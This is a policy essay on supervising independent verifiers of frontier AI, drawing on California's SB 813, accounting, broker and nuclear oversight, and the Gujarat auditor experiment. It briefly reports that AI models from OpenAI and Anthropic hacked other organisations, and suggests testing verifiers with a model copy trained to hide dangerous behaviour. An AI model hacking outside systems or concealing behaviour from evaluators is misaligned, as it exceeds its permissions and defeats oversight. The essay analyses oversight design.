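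The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, are another warning about weak supervision. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft. Before the crashes, government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the FAA's oversight was inadequate. An independent verifier would have been less beholden to Boeing, but an underfunded supervisor could also overlook the verifier's failures.

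Better funding doesn't fully answer Scholl, who also points out that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of only $745,000. A fine that small would not deter the verifier in the earlier example, even if the supervisor caught it every time, because cutting corners saved it $1 million. A supervisor therefore needs penalties large enough to deter a verifier without shutting it down.

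### A state agency: California

California has given the job of supervising verifiers to an existing state body, the Government Operations Agency. Under SB 813 as enacted, the agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how a verifier can apply for designation as an IVO, what qualifications it needs and when it can lose that designation.

A more ambitious version of the bill, from June, would have created a seven-member commission with seats for large and small AI businesses, a safety researcher, civil society, workers, the state accountancy board and the attorney general. According to the Assembly's privacy committee, the commission would have written two sets of standards for AI systems, one for meeting legal requirements and a tougher one for going well beyond them. The enacted law contains neither the commission nor the standards. Applicants will propose their own tests and methods, and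 the agency will decide whether they are competent to use them, so California will approve verifiers without deciding how safe a model has to be.

The law is firmer about independence. When the agency decides who qualifies, it must consider whether the IVO can reach its conclusions free of the developer's control and doesn't depend on the developer for its operations or management. The developer may pay the IVO at "reasonable market rates", but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a good report but doesn't stop the developer from hiring a more lenient IVO the following year.

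The weakest part of the agency's supervision is checking what IVOs do. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report that summarises its methods and describes changes to its funding and governance. The report doesn't have to include what the IVO found at any developer, and the law doesn't require the agency to inspect IVOs or repeat any of their work. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO that misrepresents facts, has conflicts of interest, keeps poor records or fails to protect its computers. Without inspections, though, the agency might learn of such problems only from a whistleblower, a competitor or an accident. The law also doesn't provide for fines.

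No developer has to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit that followed one of the standards identified under the law, but the audit doesn't settle the case. SB 813 alone therefore gives developers little reason to choose a designated verifier. Its main value is that California will have a working list of qualified verifiers if the legislature later makes checks compulsory. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the legislature. The groups could produce some of the standards the law lacks.

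Its companion, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors. A draft in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* applied to audits carried out under state statutes, so its scope would depend on how many other laws called for audits. An early version on LegiPlex would have required auditors to submit their contact details, the kinds of AI they could audit, a description of up to 200 words and a full account of their procedures. They could also have listed qualifications. They would have had to follow "generally accepted industry best practices".

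A registry like this lets customers see who is in business and lets other experts criticise the procedures. But it doesn't test competence, and the best-practice rule has little effect in a field with hardly any accepted practices, so the verifier that sells the $1 million check could probably describe it well enough to enrol.

Two other states have moved more cautiously. Virginia has committed only to studying the idea. Connecticut's voluntary pilot should teach its officials more, because they will deal with real applicants and learn what supervision costs. But the companies that volunteer will probably be the careful ones, so the pilot may not show how verifiers behave with a client that is trying to hide something.

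### A chartered board: the accounting model

The United States chose a different kind of body to supervise financial auditors. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that supervises the firms that audit listed companies. The board is formally private but has powers that ordinary associations lack. The SEC appoints its five members, approves its rules and budget, and hears appeals against its penalties.

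An accounting firm can't audit a listed company in the United States unless it has registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board writes auditing standards and inspects firms to see whether they follow them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most of the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose particular audits, read the working papers and question the auditors. The board publishes the shortcomings they find, but it publishes criticisms of a firm's general quality controls only if the firm doesn't fix the problems within a year.

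The board can censure a firm, fine it, limit its work or cancel its registration, and it can ban individual accountants. The 2002 law allowed fines of up to $15 million for a firm's deliberate or reckless violations, and inflation adjustments have since raised the limit. In 2024 the board fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million after hundreds of employees cheated on training exams. Fines of this size let the board hurt a large firm without depriving its clients of an auditor.

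The board also has a secure income, because listed companies must pay it a levy based mainly on their market value, and brokers pay a smaller share. Its budget for 2025 was almost $400 million, about five times the $80 million that 20 AI checks would cost at $4 million each. A supervisor of AI verifiers could be much smaller, but copying the levy would solve the free-riding problem of a voluntary fund. It would also separate the supervisor's income from the verifiers' fees, so the supervisor wouldn't lose money by expelling a verifier.

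Two decades of inspections haven't made auditors reliably thorough. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that in 46 per cent of the audits they examined, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure fell to 39 per cent the next year. The average audit is probably better than this, because the inspectors choose many audits that look risky. But the rate is high enough to suggest that poor work can persist even when strict supervision exposes it.

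Verifiers can also corrupt the inspections. Between 2015 and 2017, current and former board employees helped KPMG staff in the United States obtain confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. The lists let the firm review those audits before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid $50 million to settle the SEC's case. An AI supervisor would face similar pressure, because it would hire from the same small group of specialists as the verifiers and the developers.

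In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a similar body for AI. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh want Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would oversee AI auditing firms and accredit those that met minimum standards. Developers that opted in would pay a fee to support new and existing auditors. The clearinghouse would also assign auditors to developers. The accounting board has never assigned auditors, and listed companies still choose their own.

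Assigning auditors to developers would remove a developer's power to reward a lenient auditor with repeat business, and there is evidence from other industries that this helps. The supervisor could also send less work to auditors that did it badly. A clearinghouse could use this penalty more readily than it could revoke an accreditation.

The clearinghouse would have a great deal of power over auditors because it would accredit, fund and assign them. An auditor that upsets one developer today can look for work with another, but one that upset the clearinghouse might have no other source of work. Officials who wanted a favoured company to pass could use that power to put pressure on auditors. Garcia and Siegel Singh expect more partisan influence over federal agencies after recent Supreme Court decisions, including one on the president's power to dismiss agency heads, and they see private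 auditors as a way to keep the technical work neutral. Private auditors would help only if the clearinghouse could resist that influence. It might publish its assignment rules in advance and choose at random among qualified auditors, which would make favouritism easier to spot.

The opt-in fee is also weaker than the accounting levy, because a developer that expected a harsh auditor could stay out and hire one it preferred. The clearinghouse would have more influence if Illinois, for example, accepted only accredited auditors under its audit law. A developer could then stay out only by breaking the law or keeping its models below the law's threshold.

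Even a chartered board depends on politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the accounting board and hand its work to the SEC, though the Senate dropped the plan.

### An industry body: brokers and nuclear plants

An industry can also supervise itself through an association whose members agree to be checked. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them. Its members fund it, and the SEC supervises it.

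Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong to FINRA. This requirement creates demand for FINRA's examinations, because a broker that refused one would have to leave the business. Congress could similarly allow only members of a registered association to train AI models above a certain size. The association could then require every member to pass a check by an approved verifier.

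Members fund the association and have expertise it needs, so they may gain influence over it. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had served on the board of FINRA's predecessor. His brokerage was a member, but he ran the fraud through an advisory business outside FINRA's authority. The SEC had authority over that business and also missed the fraud. An AI association would have a similar gap if its rules covered released models but not models that developers used only internally.

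Courts may also limit what a private body can do. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel a member before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI association with the power to put a developer out of business would probably also need a government agency to review its decisions.

In the American nuclear industry, membership spread without such a law. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every such company now belongs. Teams of INPO staff and employees from other plants visit each plant about every two years, watch its operators at work and grade it. INPO keeps the grades confidential but shares them with the heads of the member companies, so a poor grade embarrasses a chief executive in front of his peers.

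Operators had two strong reasons to join. They feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against every plant, and the industry's mutual insurer required membership. A similar requirement could work for AI if developers needed something from one or a few suppliers. Insurers could demand membership, although the largest developers can do without insurance. Cloud companies could refuse to rent computers to non-members, but two of them, Google and Microsoft, also build AI models, so competitors might suspect them of using safety as an excuse to keep others out.

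INPO still needed the government, because its judgment counted for far more once the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had shown that it would close a plant. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after finding operators asleep at work. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

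The Frontier Model Forum would be the obvious starting point for an AI version, since the main developers already belong. Members don't currently have to pass an outside check, so the Forum would have to make passing one a condition of membership and be willing to expel a founder that failed.

The table compares the four existing bodies. California's agency and the accounting board supervise verifiers, while FINRA and INPO examine the companies themselves.

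| Body | Who has to submit | How it checks | Strongest penalty | Who pays for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's agency under SB 813 | Verifiers that want to be IVOs | Applications and annual reports | Loss of IVO status | The state, as the law sets no levy |
| Accounting board (PCAOB) | Firms that audit listed companies | Regular inspections of audits | Loss of registration and large fines | Listed companies and brokers |
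| FINRA | Nearly all brokers that serve the public | Examinations of members | Expulsion, with SEC review | Members |
| INPO | Nuclear operators that need its insurer | Visits about every two years | Loss of membership | Members |

The accounting board is the best model for supervising AI verifiers, because it combines inspections with a secure income and penalties it can realistically impose. Visits by experts from other companies, like those INPO arranges, would be useful in AI, but developers would be reluctant to show competitors their unreleased models. An industry body also needs a government that will act when a member ignores it, so Congress or a state would have to set up most of the government oversight anyway.

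### Could the state do the checking itself?

To tell a good check from a bad one, a supervisor needs much the same specialists, computers and access as a verifier. If a government can get these, it could perhaps examine the developers itself and avoid the conflicts of interest that come with a private market.

Hadfield and Clark answer that a government might have to oversee only five or ten private regulators instead of, say, 1,000 companies. This is a good argument when the AI is used in hiring or banking, but it fails for frontier AI, where there may be no more developers than verifiers.

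Sampling saves more. If a verifier's fee is $3 million and the supervisor can do the same work for the same price, examining developers 20 times a year would cost the state $60 million, while repeating four of the verifiers' 20 checks would cost $12 million. But $48 million is a small saving for a national government if the risk is a catastrophe. The case for private verifiers therefore has to depend mainly on the points Brundage and colleagues make about staffing and concentrated power, and on the chance that competing verifiers will invent better tests.

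Governments have divided auditing work in several ways. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit regimes, mostly American, in high-risk industries, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts. It splits each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, then looks at who does each step: a public body, an auditor appointed by a public body, an auditor chosen by the company, or the company itself.

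Public bodies do more of the work in audits that Stein and colleagues call "critical", where the possible harm to outsiders is large, the risks are uncertain, the information is sensitive and the company's claims are expensive to verify. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in collecting the evidence, judging it and judging the auditors. With devices that emit radio signals, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors, because there are too many devices for officials to examine each one and the potential harm is fairly low. Public bodies also do more in industries with few companies.

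Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in the most sensitive model tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings or deal with weapons, because the frontier AI industry is concentrated and its risks are uncertain and could be catastrophic. Officials might work in a team with specialists they appoint and the developer's senior staff. Under public oversight, private verifiers could handle most audits of management and security, as well as tests that need only a model's ordinary inputs and outputs.

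Their recommendation is sensible, but the study is weaker evidence than it may appear. It shows how governments have divided the work in nine cases but doesn't measure whether the audits prevented harm. Aviation is one of its examples of heavy public involvement, yet the FAA's oversight of the 737 MAX failed. Private firms are also an awkward fit for security audits, because a verifier that examines how a developer protects its model weights learns how someone might steal them. A government could reserve the most sensitive parts for staff with security clearance and leave routine checks to private firms.

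Auditors appointed by a public body are a useful compromise, because they have a reason to be thorough, at least if officials reward quality. Stein and colleagues suggest that officials choose private auditors from a pool according to their expertise. The state would still need capable staff, potentially hundreds by their rough estimate in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU, though supervising 20 checks a year would probably take far fewer people than running a full public testing programme.

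The government has good reasons to do some testing itself, even if private verifiers do most of it. Officials can use classified information about weapons that a biologist at a private verifier may never see. Running their own tests would also keep officials' skills up to date and give them independent results to compare with a verifier's report. If a government team took a week to find a serious weakness that a licensed verifier had missed in three months, the supervisor would have reason to inspect that verifier next.

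Current American government testing falls short of this. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation works through voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on national security (Hatheway 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). In August 2026 Axios reported that the White House would not publish its new framework for voluntary testing. Outsiders therefore can't learn which companies it covers, who the evaluators are or what criteria they use, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*.

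Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report on how a model helps with a cyberattack could help an attacker. But if the criteria are secret too, outsiders can't tell whether officials passed a model because it was safe or because they favoured the company. Private verifiers that publish their methods and conclusions would make favouritism harder to hide, since officials would have to explain why they approved a model that an outside verifier considered dangerous.

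## How choosing and paying the verifier affects its findings

A verifier that reports bad news may lose its client. The client may also look for a verifier that demands less and judges more leniently, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". A supervisor that can revoke licences gives the verifier an incentive to report bad news anyway, and a short calculation shows how strong that incentive must be.

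### When it pays to be strict

Suppose a verifier can save $1 million by cutting corners on a check. It also thinks a strict report would create a 40 per cent chance of losing the developer's next contract, which is worth $5 million in profit. Leniency therefore gains it $3 million, made up of the $1 million saving and $2 million in expected profit from the contract. If the supervisor catches it, the verifier loses a licence worth $15 million in future profit. At a 20 per cent chance of detection, the expected loss is also $3 million, so the verifier stays strict only if the chance is higher than that.

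If the developer can't choose its verifier, the verifier doesn't risk losing a contract by writing a strict report. It then gains only the $1 million it saves by being lenient, and about a 7 per cent chance of being caught is enough to prevent that.

A verifier generally gains financially from being strict when *p* × *L* > *c* + *q* × *B*, where *p* is the chance that the supervisor catches a lenient verifier, *L* is the value of the licence, *c* is the cost saved by checking less thoroughly, *q* is the chance that a strict report loses the contract, and *B* is the value of the contract. Taking the choice of verifier away from the developer removes *q* × *B*.

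The supervisor in the previous section repeated one check in five and exposed bad work in half of those repeats, so bad work had a 10 per cent chance of being detected. That would keep this verifier strict if someone else assigned it to the developer, but not if the developer chose it. To keep it strict under client-pays (where the developer chooses and pays its verifier), the supervisor would have to repeat more than eight of the 20 checks a year instead of four. Each repeat costs $3 million, so this would add at least $12 million a year.

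The calculation counts only one contract, although a reputation for leniency could attract other developers and a reputation for rigour could attract customers who want reports they can trust. It assumes the supervisor revokes the licence whenever it finds bad work, and that a careful verifier never makes an honest mistake. It also treats the verifier as one person weighing gains against losses. Many verifiers would be strict out of conviction, while others might be lenient without noticing, because people find it hard to stay impartial about a client they work with closely.

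### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when clients can no longer choose their verifier comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, a court order had required highly polluting plants there to hire an auditor every year. The auditor was supposed to measure the plant's emissions on three visits and send the readings to the regulator. Auditors had to requalify every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently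 not taking all the measurements. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300.

The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new scheme with four parts:

- A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
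- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated some readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particles in smoke, auditors reported that 7 per cent of these plants were over the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59 per cent were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

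The new scheme reduced these false readings by about 80 per cent. At least part of this drop came from auditors changing how they reported, rather than from more honest auditors joining. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution at plants that hadn't chosen them. But some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new scheme still put 39 per cent of their smoke readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent for the colleges.

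Plants in the new scheme then polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. A few very dirty plants account for much of this difference, which falls to 0.11 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because mainly the worst polluters cleaned up. They had the most to fear from the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was slightly over. Honest reports changed behaviour where a bad report had serious consequences, so an honest report on an AI developer may achieve little if the developer can ignore it.

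Every plant in the scheme got all of its parts, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Repeating auditors' work may have helped too, because auditors whose work the colleges had recently repeated became more accurate even at plants under the old system, where they had not expected anyone to check.

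Duflo and colleagues argue that back-checks, central payment and the assignment of auditors depend on one another. If back-checks were the only change, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. Central payment alone would still let plants shop for a lenient auditor, and auditors who were assigned but paid too little would still skip the measurements. If this argument is right, a pooled fund for AI verification would do little for honesty as long as developers could choose the verifiers it paid.

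The scheme cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively put the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300. Gujarat later adopted random assignment in a revised audit scheme dated January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* explains that the state also requires someone to double-check auditors' work. A government can therefore run such a system outside an experiment. It is less certain that the improvement lasts, since two years may be too short for auditors to start colluding with the people who check their work.

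### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies sold their ratings to investors until the 1970s, when they began to charge the companies whose debt they rated. This later let banks shop for top ratings on their mortgage securities. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

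That record alone doesn't prove that the fees were to blame. The agencies also relied on models that badly underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, and an agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake. Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues are better evidence. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors, gave the same companies. The gap between the ratings was wider when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake, as the strictness calculation predicts. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's surveillance staff judged complex debt more accurately than the team that issued the ratings, which was closer to the business side. The difference between the two groups' judgments predicted later downgrades, so at least some people at the agency could evidently tell that the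 ratings were too generous.

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a plan by Senator Al Franken to take the choice of rating agency away from the banks. A board overseen by the SEC would have assigned an agency to give each new bundle of loans its initial rating. Negotiators from the two houses weakened the plan before it became part of the Dodd-Frank Act. The final law required the SEC to study the problem and then introduce an assignment system unless it found a better alternative. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but never set up the system.

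Opponents had argued that assignment would weaken the rating agencies' incentive to compete on quality and make ratings look government-endorsed. Those objections are serious, but the plan's fate also shows how easily a reform can disappear when legislators leave the final decision to a regulator. Supporters of assignment for AI verifiers would do better to write assignment into the law itself.

Smaller reforms did go through. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the credit rating agencies to agree that banks would pay them upfront. A bank could then no longer withhold the whole fee because it disliked the result, though it could still take its next bundle of mortgages to another agency.

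### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen is a harder case for the strictness calculation, because it had a lot to lose. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, which together made up less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue. Early in 2001 Carl Bass, one of the firm's internal accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's accounts. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off the work.

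By the end of 2001, Enron had admitted to overstating its past profits by nearly $600 million and filed for bankruptcy. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded documents about the audit, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing listed companies that summer, after its customers had left. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

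Andersen risked a business worth billions of dollars to keep Enron, a client worth $52 million a year. Its partners may have thought nobody would ever find out about their leniency. More troublingly, the partners who handled Enron may have had more to gain from keeping the client than they personally stood to lose, even though leniency was a terrible bet for the firm. A supervisor of AI verifiers should therefore be able to ban individuals as well as revoke firms' licences.

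The $27 million Enron paid its auditor for other work made it a more valuable client to keep. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the other services auditors could sell to companies they audit. It did not require companies to change audit firms regularly, although three former SEC chairmen had spoken in favour of this.

### Payments that reward vigilance

Fees can also make verifiers stricter if they reward the right thing. In *Both eyes open*, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The-Anh Han test the two kinds of payment from the previous section, bounties and default payments, in a model with 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good tests. The companies see this decision, then choose whether to develop AI safely or skip precautions and get to market faster. Over time, regulators and companies copy peers who earn more.

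In the main example, good tests cost one unit more than poor ones and catch an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, while poor tests never catch one. The government offers regulators 1.2 units for each company. With a bounty, a regulator with good tests catches nobody because its clients behave safely, so it ends up one unit worse off than a regulator with poor tests.

If the government pays every regulator $1.2 million but takes the money back when a regulator misses unsafe behaviour, investing in good tests becomes profitable. A regulator with good tests has safe clients, so it keeps the payment and ends up $200,000 ahead. A regulator with poor tests loses the payment and is left with nothing. Many of the regulators in the model therefore invest in good tests, though not all do.

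In the model, very generous payments keep regulators strict even when society would gain more from faster development, so paying more isn't always better. This problem matters less when accidents mostly hurt outsiders, as they might with frontier AI.

The result depends on some generous assumptions. One is that the government always finds out when a regulator has missed something. If it found only one miss in five, a careless regulator would usually keep its money, and the payment would have to exceed $5 million to make a $1 million investment in good tests worthwhile. The model also assumes that companies know how good a regulator's tests are before they decide how to behave, which a real developer might not. It matches each company with a regulator, so a company can't leave a strict one for a more lenient one. The model includes shopping for regulators only indirectly, as one reason strict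 regulators might earn less.

The model also leaves out bribery and other collusion. The three researchers warn that a company racing to be first to market might reward a friendly regulator with more than any government would pay. Their case against bounties is stronger than their case for the alternative, because bounties fail even when the government sees everything and nobody is corrupt, while the alternative may depend on both assumptions.

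### Would competition reward speed or rigour?

Andrew Freedman of Fathom thinks competition between verifiers can work if the state sets the goal. In an article that Scholl quotes, Freedman argued that verifiers could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Experts would assess the risk, and officials would decide how much of it to accept.

Freedman also compares his plan with the present, when developers mostly check themselves. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations, Freedman and Gillian Hadfield (2026) pointed out that the public knew about the incidents only because the companies had chosen to reveal them. They argued that no independent institution would have discovered them otherwise.

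Scholl expects competition to make verifiers fast and cheap instead of careful. A verifier that did more than the government's minimum would take more of its clients' time and money, and they could switch to a competitor that did less. Customers wouldn't necessarily object. Someone buying a building wants strict fire rules because they could lose the building, but a business buying an AI product may be happy for the developer to spend its time on new features, since other people bear much of the risk. Scholl also doubts that experts can keep facts out of politics, and says that vaccines are still attacked politically even though they are safe.

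Whether competition helps depends on how well the supervisor can measure the result. If it can tell whether a system leaks customers' data, for example, a verifier that finds the leaks in half the time is better, and Scholl's worry about speed mostly disappears. If it can't measure the result, verifiers can save money by skipping work that nobody will notice is missing. In Gujarat, auditors did this and sold reports for less than the cost of taking the measurements. The risk of an AI catastrophe is much harder to measure than smoke from a chimney, so Scholl has the better argument about catastrophes, while Freedman has the better one about harms that appear quickly and often.

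Freedman's comparison with the present still matters because even a mediocre verifier might find an incident that a developer would have kept secret. But if officials and customers relied heavily on the verifier's approval, they might take fewer precautions of their own, which could leave everyone less safe than having no verifier.

Assigning verifiers to developers would stop developers from shopping for them, but Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. This objection seems too strong. A verifier paid a fixed fee still has a reason to invent faster tests, because it keeps the money they save. It also has a reason to skip work, so the fixed fee has to come with back-checks. The supervisor could reward quality directly by sending more work to the most accurate verifiers, or by paying a bonus like the one in Gujarat. Verifiers would still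 compete, but to satisfy the supervisor instead of the developer. Much would then depend on how well the supervisor could judge their work.

### Rating and assigning AI verifiers

Anthropic has proposed a framework in which government agencies could rate verifiers on criteria set in advance, such as how rigorous their published reasoning is, and then randomly assign highly rated verifiers to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. Anthropic is a frontier developer, so it is suggesting that it give up its own choice of verifier. However, it says only that governments "could" do this and doesn't specify which cases count as high-stakes. The proposed federal clearinghouse would also assign auditors, but only to developers that opted in.

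Rating verifiers on their published reasoning is a sensible place to start, because other experts can read it and object. But a verifier can write a careful report about a weak test, so rating it on the report would give it a reason to spend money on writers instead of testers.

Ranking verifiers by how many problems they find would be worse. *Both eyes open* warns that a reputation system can act as a hidden bounty when a verifier's future work depends on catching bad behaviour. A verifier whose clients had become safer would fall in the rankings, and others might exaggerate small flaws to rise. A better measure is how often a verifier's findings, good and bad, match those of a back-check.

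Weil objects that a government able to judge verifiers this well would have little need for them. The Gujarat experiment is a partial answer, because engineering colleges did the back-checks rather than the regulator's staff. The colleges were qualified to measure pollution, but state rules barred them from auditing the plants in the experiment, so they weren't competing for the same work. AI has no comparable group of experts. One verifier could repeat another's work, but it might be harsh on a competitor, or go easy on one that would soon be checking it. University researchers and government testing teams would be safer choices for at least some of the repeat checks.

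Some AI checks are easy to repeat. A second team can run the same hacking test on the same saved version of a model, or read the same records to see whether the developer ran the tests it promised. A judgment about whether a model's overall risk is acceptable is much harder to repeat. If two careful teams disagree about that, the supervisor can't treat the difference as proof that one was lenient.

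Rotation, which forces a developer to change verifiers after a few years, is a weaker remedy. In the last year of its term, a verifier can't win the next contract by being lenient, so in the strictness calculation the chance of detection needed to keep it strict falls from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent. But it may still be lenient in the hope of attracting other developers. Gujarat had a three-year limit before the experiment, and auditors still filed false readings. Rotation also brings in new people who may notice what the last verifier missed, especially if the supervisor picks them.

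Changing verifiers often is also expensive when they need time to understand a developer's systems. If each new verifier spent $1 million learning them, three one-year terms would cost $3 million in learning time, compared with $1 million for a single three-year term. For this reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to complicated businesses for more than a year. A longer term gives the verifier and the developer's staff more time to become friendly, but the developer still can't offer a contract in return for a favorable report if it can neither extend the term nor end it early.

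### When there are few verifiers

Random assignment requires several qualified verifiers, and Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes the field as growing but still young. Suppose only three verifiers can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and one of them is lenient. A developer that can choose will pick the lenient one every time. Random assignment reduces that to a third of the time, so it helps a good deal even with only three verifiers. But if one of the strict verifiers has just hired someone from the developer and the other is busy, only the lenient one is available.

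One advantage of a small market is that the developer can't threaten to go elsewhere if the law requires a check and only one verifier can do it. Duflo and colleagues say that auditors also tend to have better incentives in concentrated markets because each has a more valuable reputation to protect. But they add that this hasn't been enough to keep reporting reliable in the United States, where a few firms dominated both accounting and credit ratings before the scandals in those industries.

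The supervisor could make better use of a small pool of verifiers by splitting up the work. Many firms can check whether a developer controls access to its models properly, so the supervisor could assign that part at random. For biology tests, it might have to choose the most suitable specialist, publish its reasons and ask a government team to repeat more of the work. This would offer less protection than a random draw, but more than letting the developer choose.

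Even when a verifier is assigned, developers can influence it in other ways. They can delay providing records, give free computing to the verifiers they like, or offer jobs to verifiers' staff. In a field this small, an evaluator may see the developer as a likely future employer. Anthropic suggests that evaluators might have to wait for a period before taking such a job. This would help, but it could also deter some specialists from becoming evaluators.

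### When mistakes appear late

A verifier that misses a catastrophic risk may not be found out for years, if ever, whereas a pollution auditor's false reading can come to light within days. A penalty deters less when it comes years later. For a business that expects to earn 10 per cent a year on its money, losing a $15 million licence in ten years is equivalent to losing about $5.8 million now. The table shows how this delay changes the strictness calculation.

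| Who chooses the verifier | When the verifier loses its licence | Gain from leniency | Value of the licence today | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | At once | $3 million | $15 million | 20 per cent |
| Supervisor | At once | $1 million | $15 million | 7 per cent |
| Developer | After ten years | $3 million | $5.8 million | 52 per cent |
| Supervisor | After ten years | $1 million | $5.8 million | 17 per cent |

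Assignment helps in both cases, but a supervisor that waits for accidents would still need to catch one lenient verifier in six. It is very unlikely to do so, because catastrophes are too rare to expose most lenient verifiers. The supervisor therefore has to find mistakes soon after each check.

Besides repeating verifiers' checks, the supervisor could plant problems for them to find. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, the supervisor could arrange for a copy of a model to be trained to hide a dangerous behaviour, or put evidence of an unreported incident into the records that the verifier will read.

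A single planted problem wouldn't prove much, because careful verifiers miss things too. Suppose a careful verifier finds 80 per cent of planted problems and a careless one finds 20 per cent. If the supervisor plants five and fails any verifier that misses three or more, it would catch about 94 per cent of careless verifiers and wrongly fail about 6 per cent of careful ones. With only 20 checks a year, the supervisor would have to plant several problems in the same check to get a result this clear quickly.

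The developer would probably have to help plant the problems, so a few of its staff would know what they were and could tell a verifier they liked. The test would also cover only dangers that somebody had already thought of, so a verifier could find every planted problem and still miss a new kind of failure. Neither the developer nor the supervisor would know until the failure happened.

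## What verifiers may see and publish

A verifier can report only what the developer lets it see and its contract lets it publish. Suppose two verifiers test how well a developer monitors its AI agents, and both find that the monitors miss 30 per cent of harmful actions. One contract lets the verifier publish that figure. The other lets the developer remove confidential information, and the developer decides that the figure is confidential, so the public reads only that there is "room for improvement". Both reports are equally useful to the developer, but a customer or insurer can use only the one with the figure.

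In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement (METR 2026). OpenAI provided the finished model, a version of it without the usual guardrails, and access to the raw chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it answers. But METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers can take it into account, but they can't tell what OpenAI would have refused to approve.

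### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels differ mainly in how much the verifier has to take on trust.

An AAL-1 audit examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the developer. The best existing assessments had reached only this level in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. For AAL-2, the verifier needs more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

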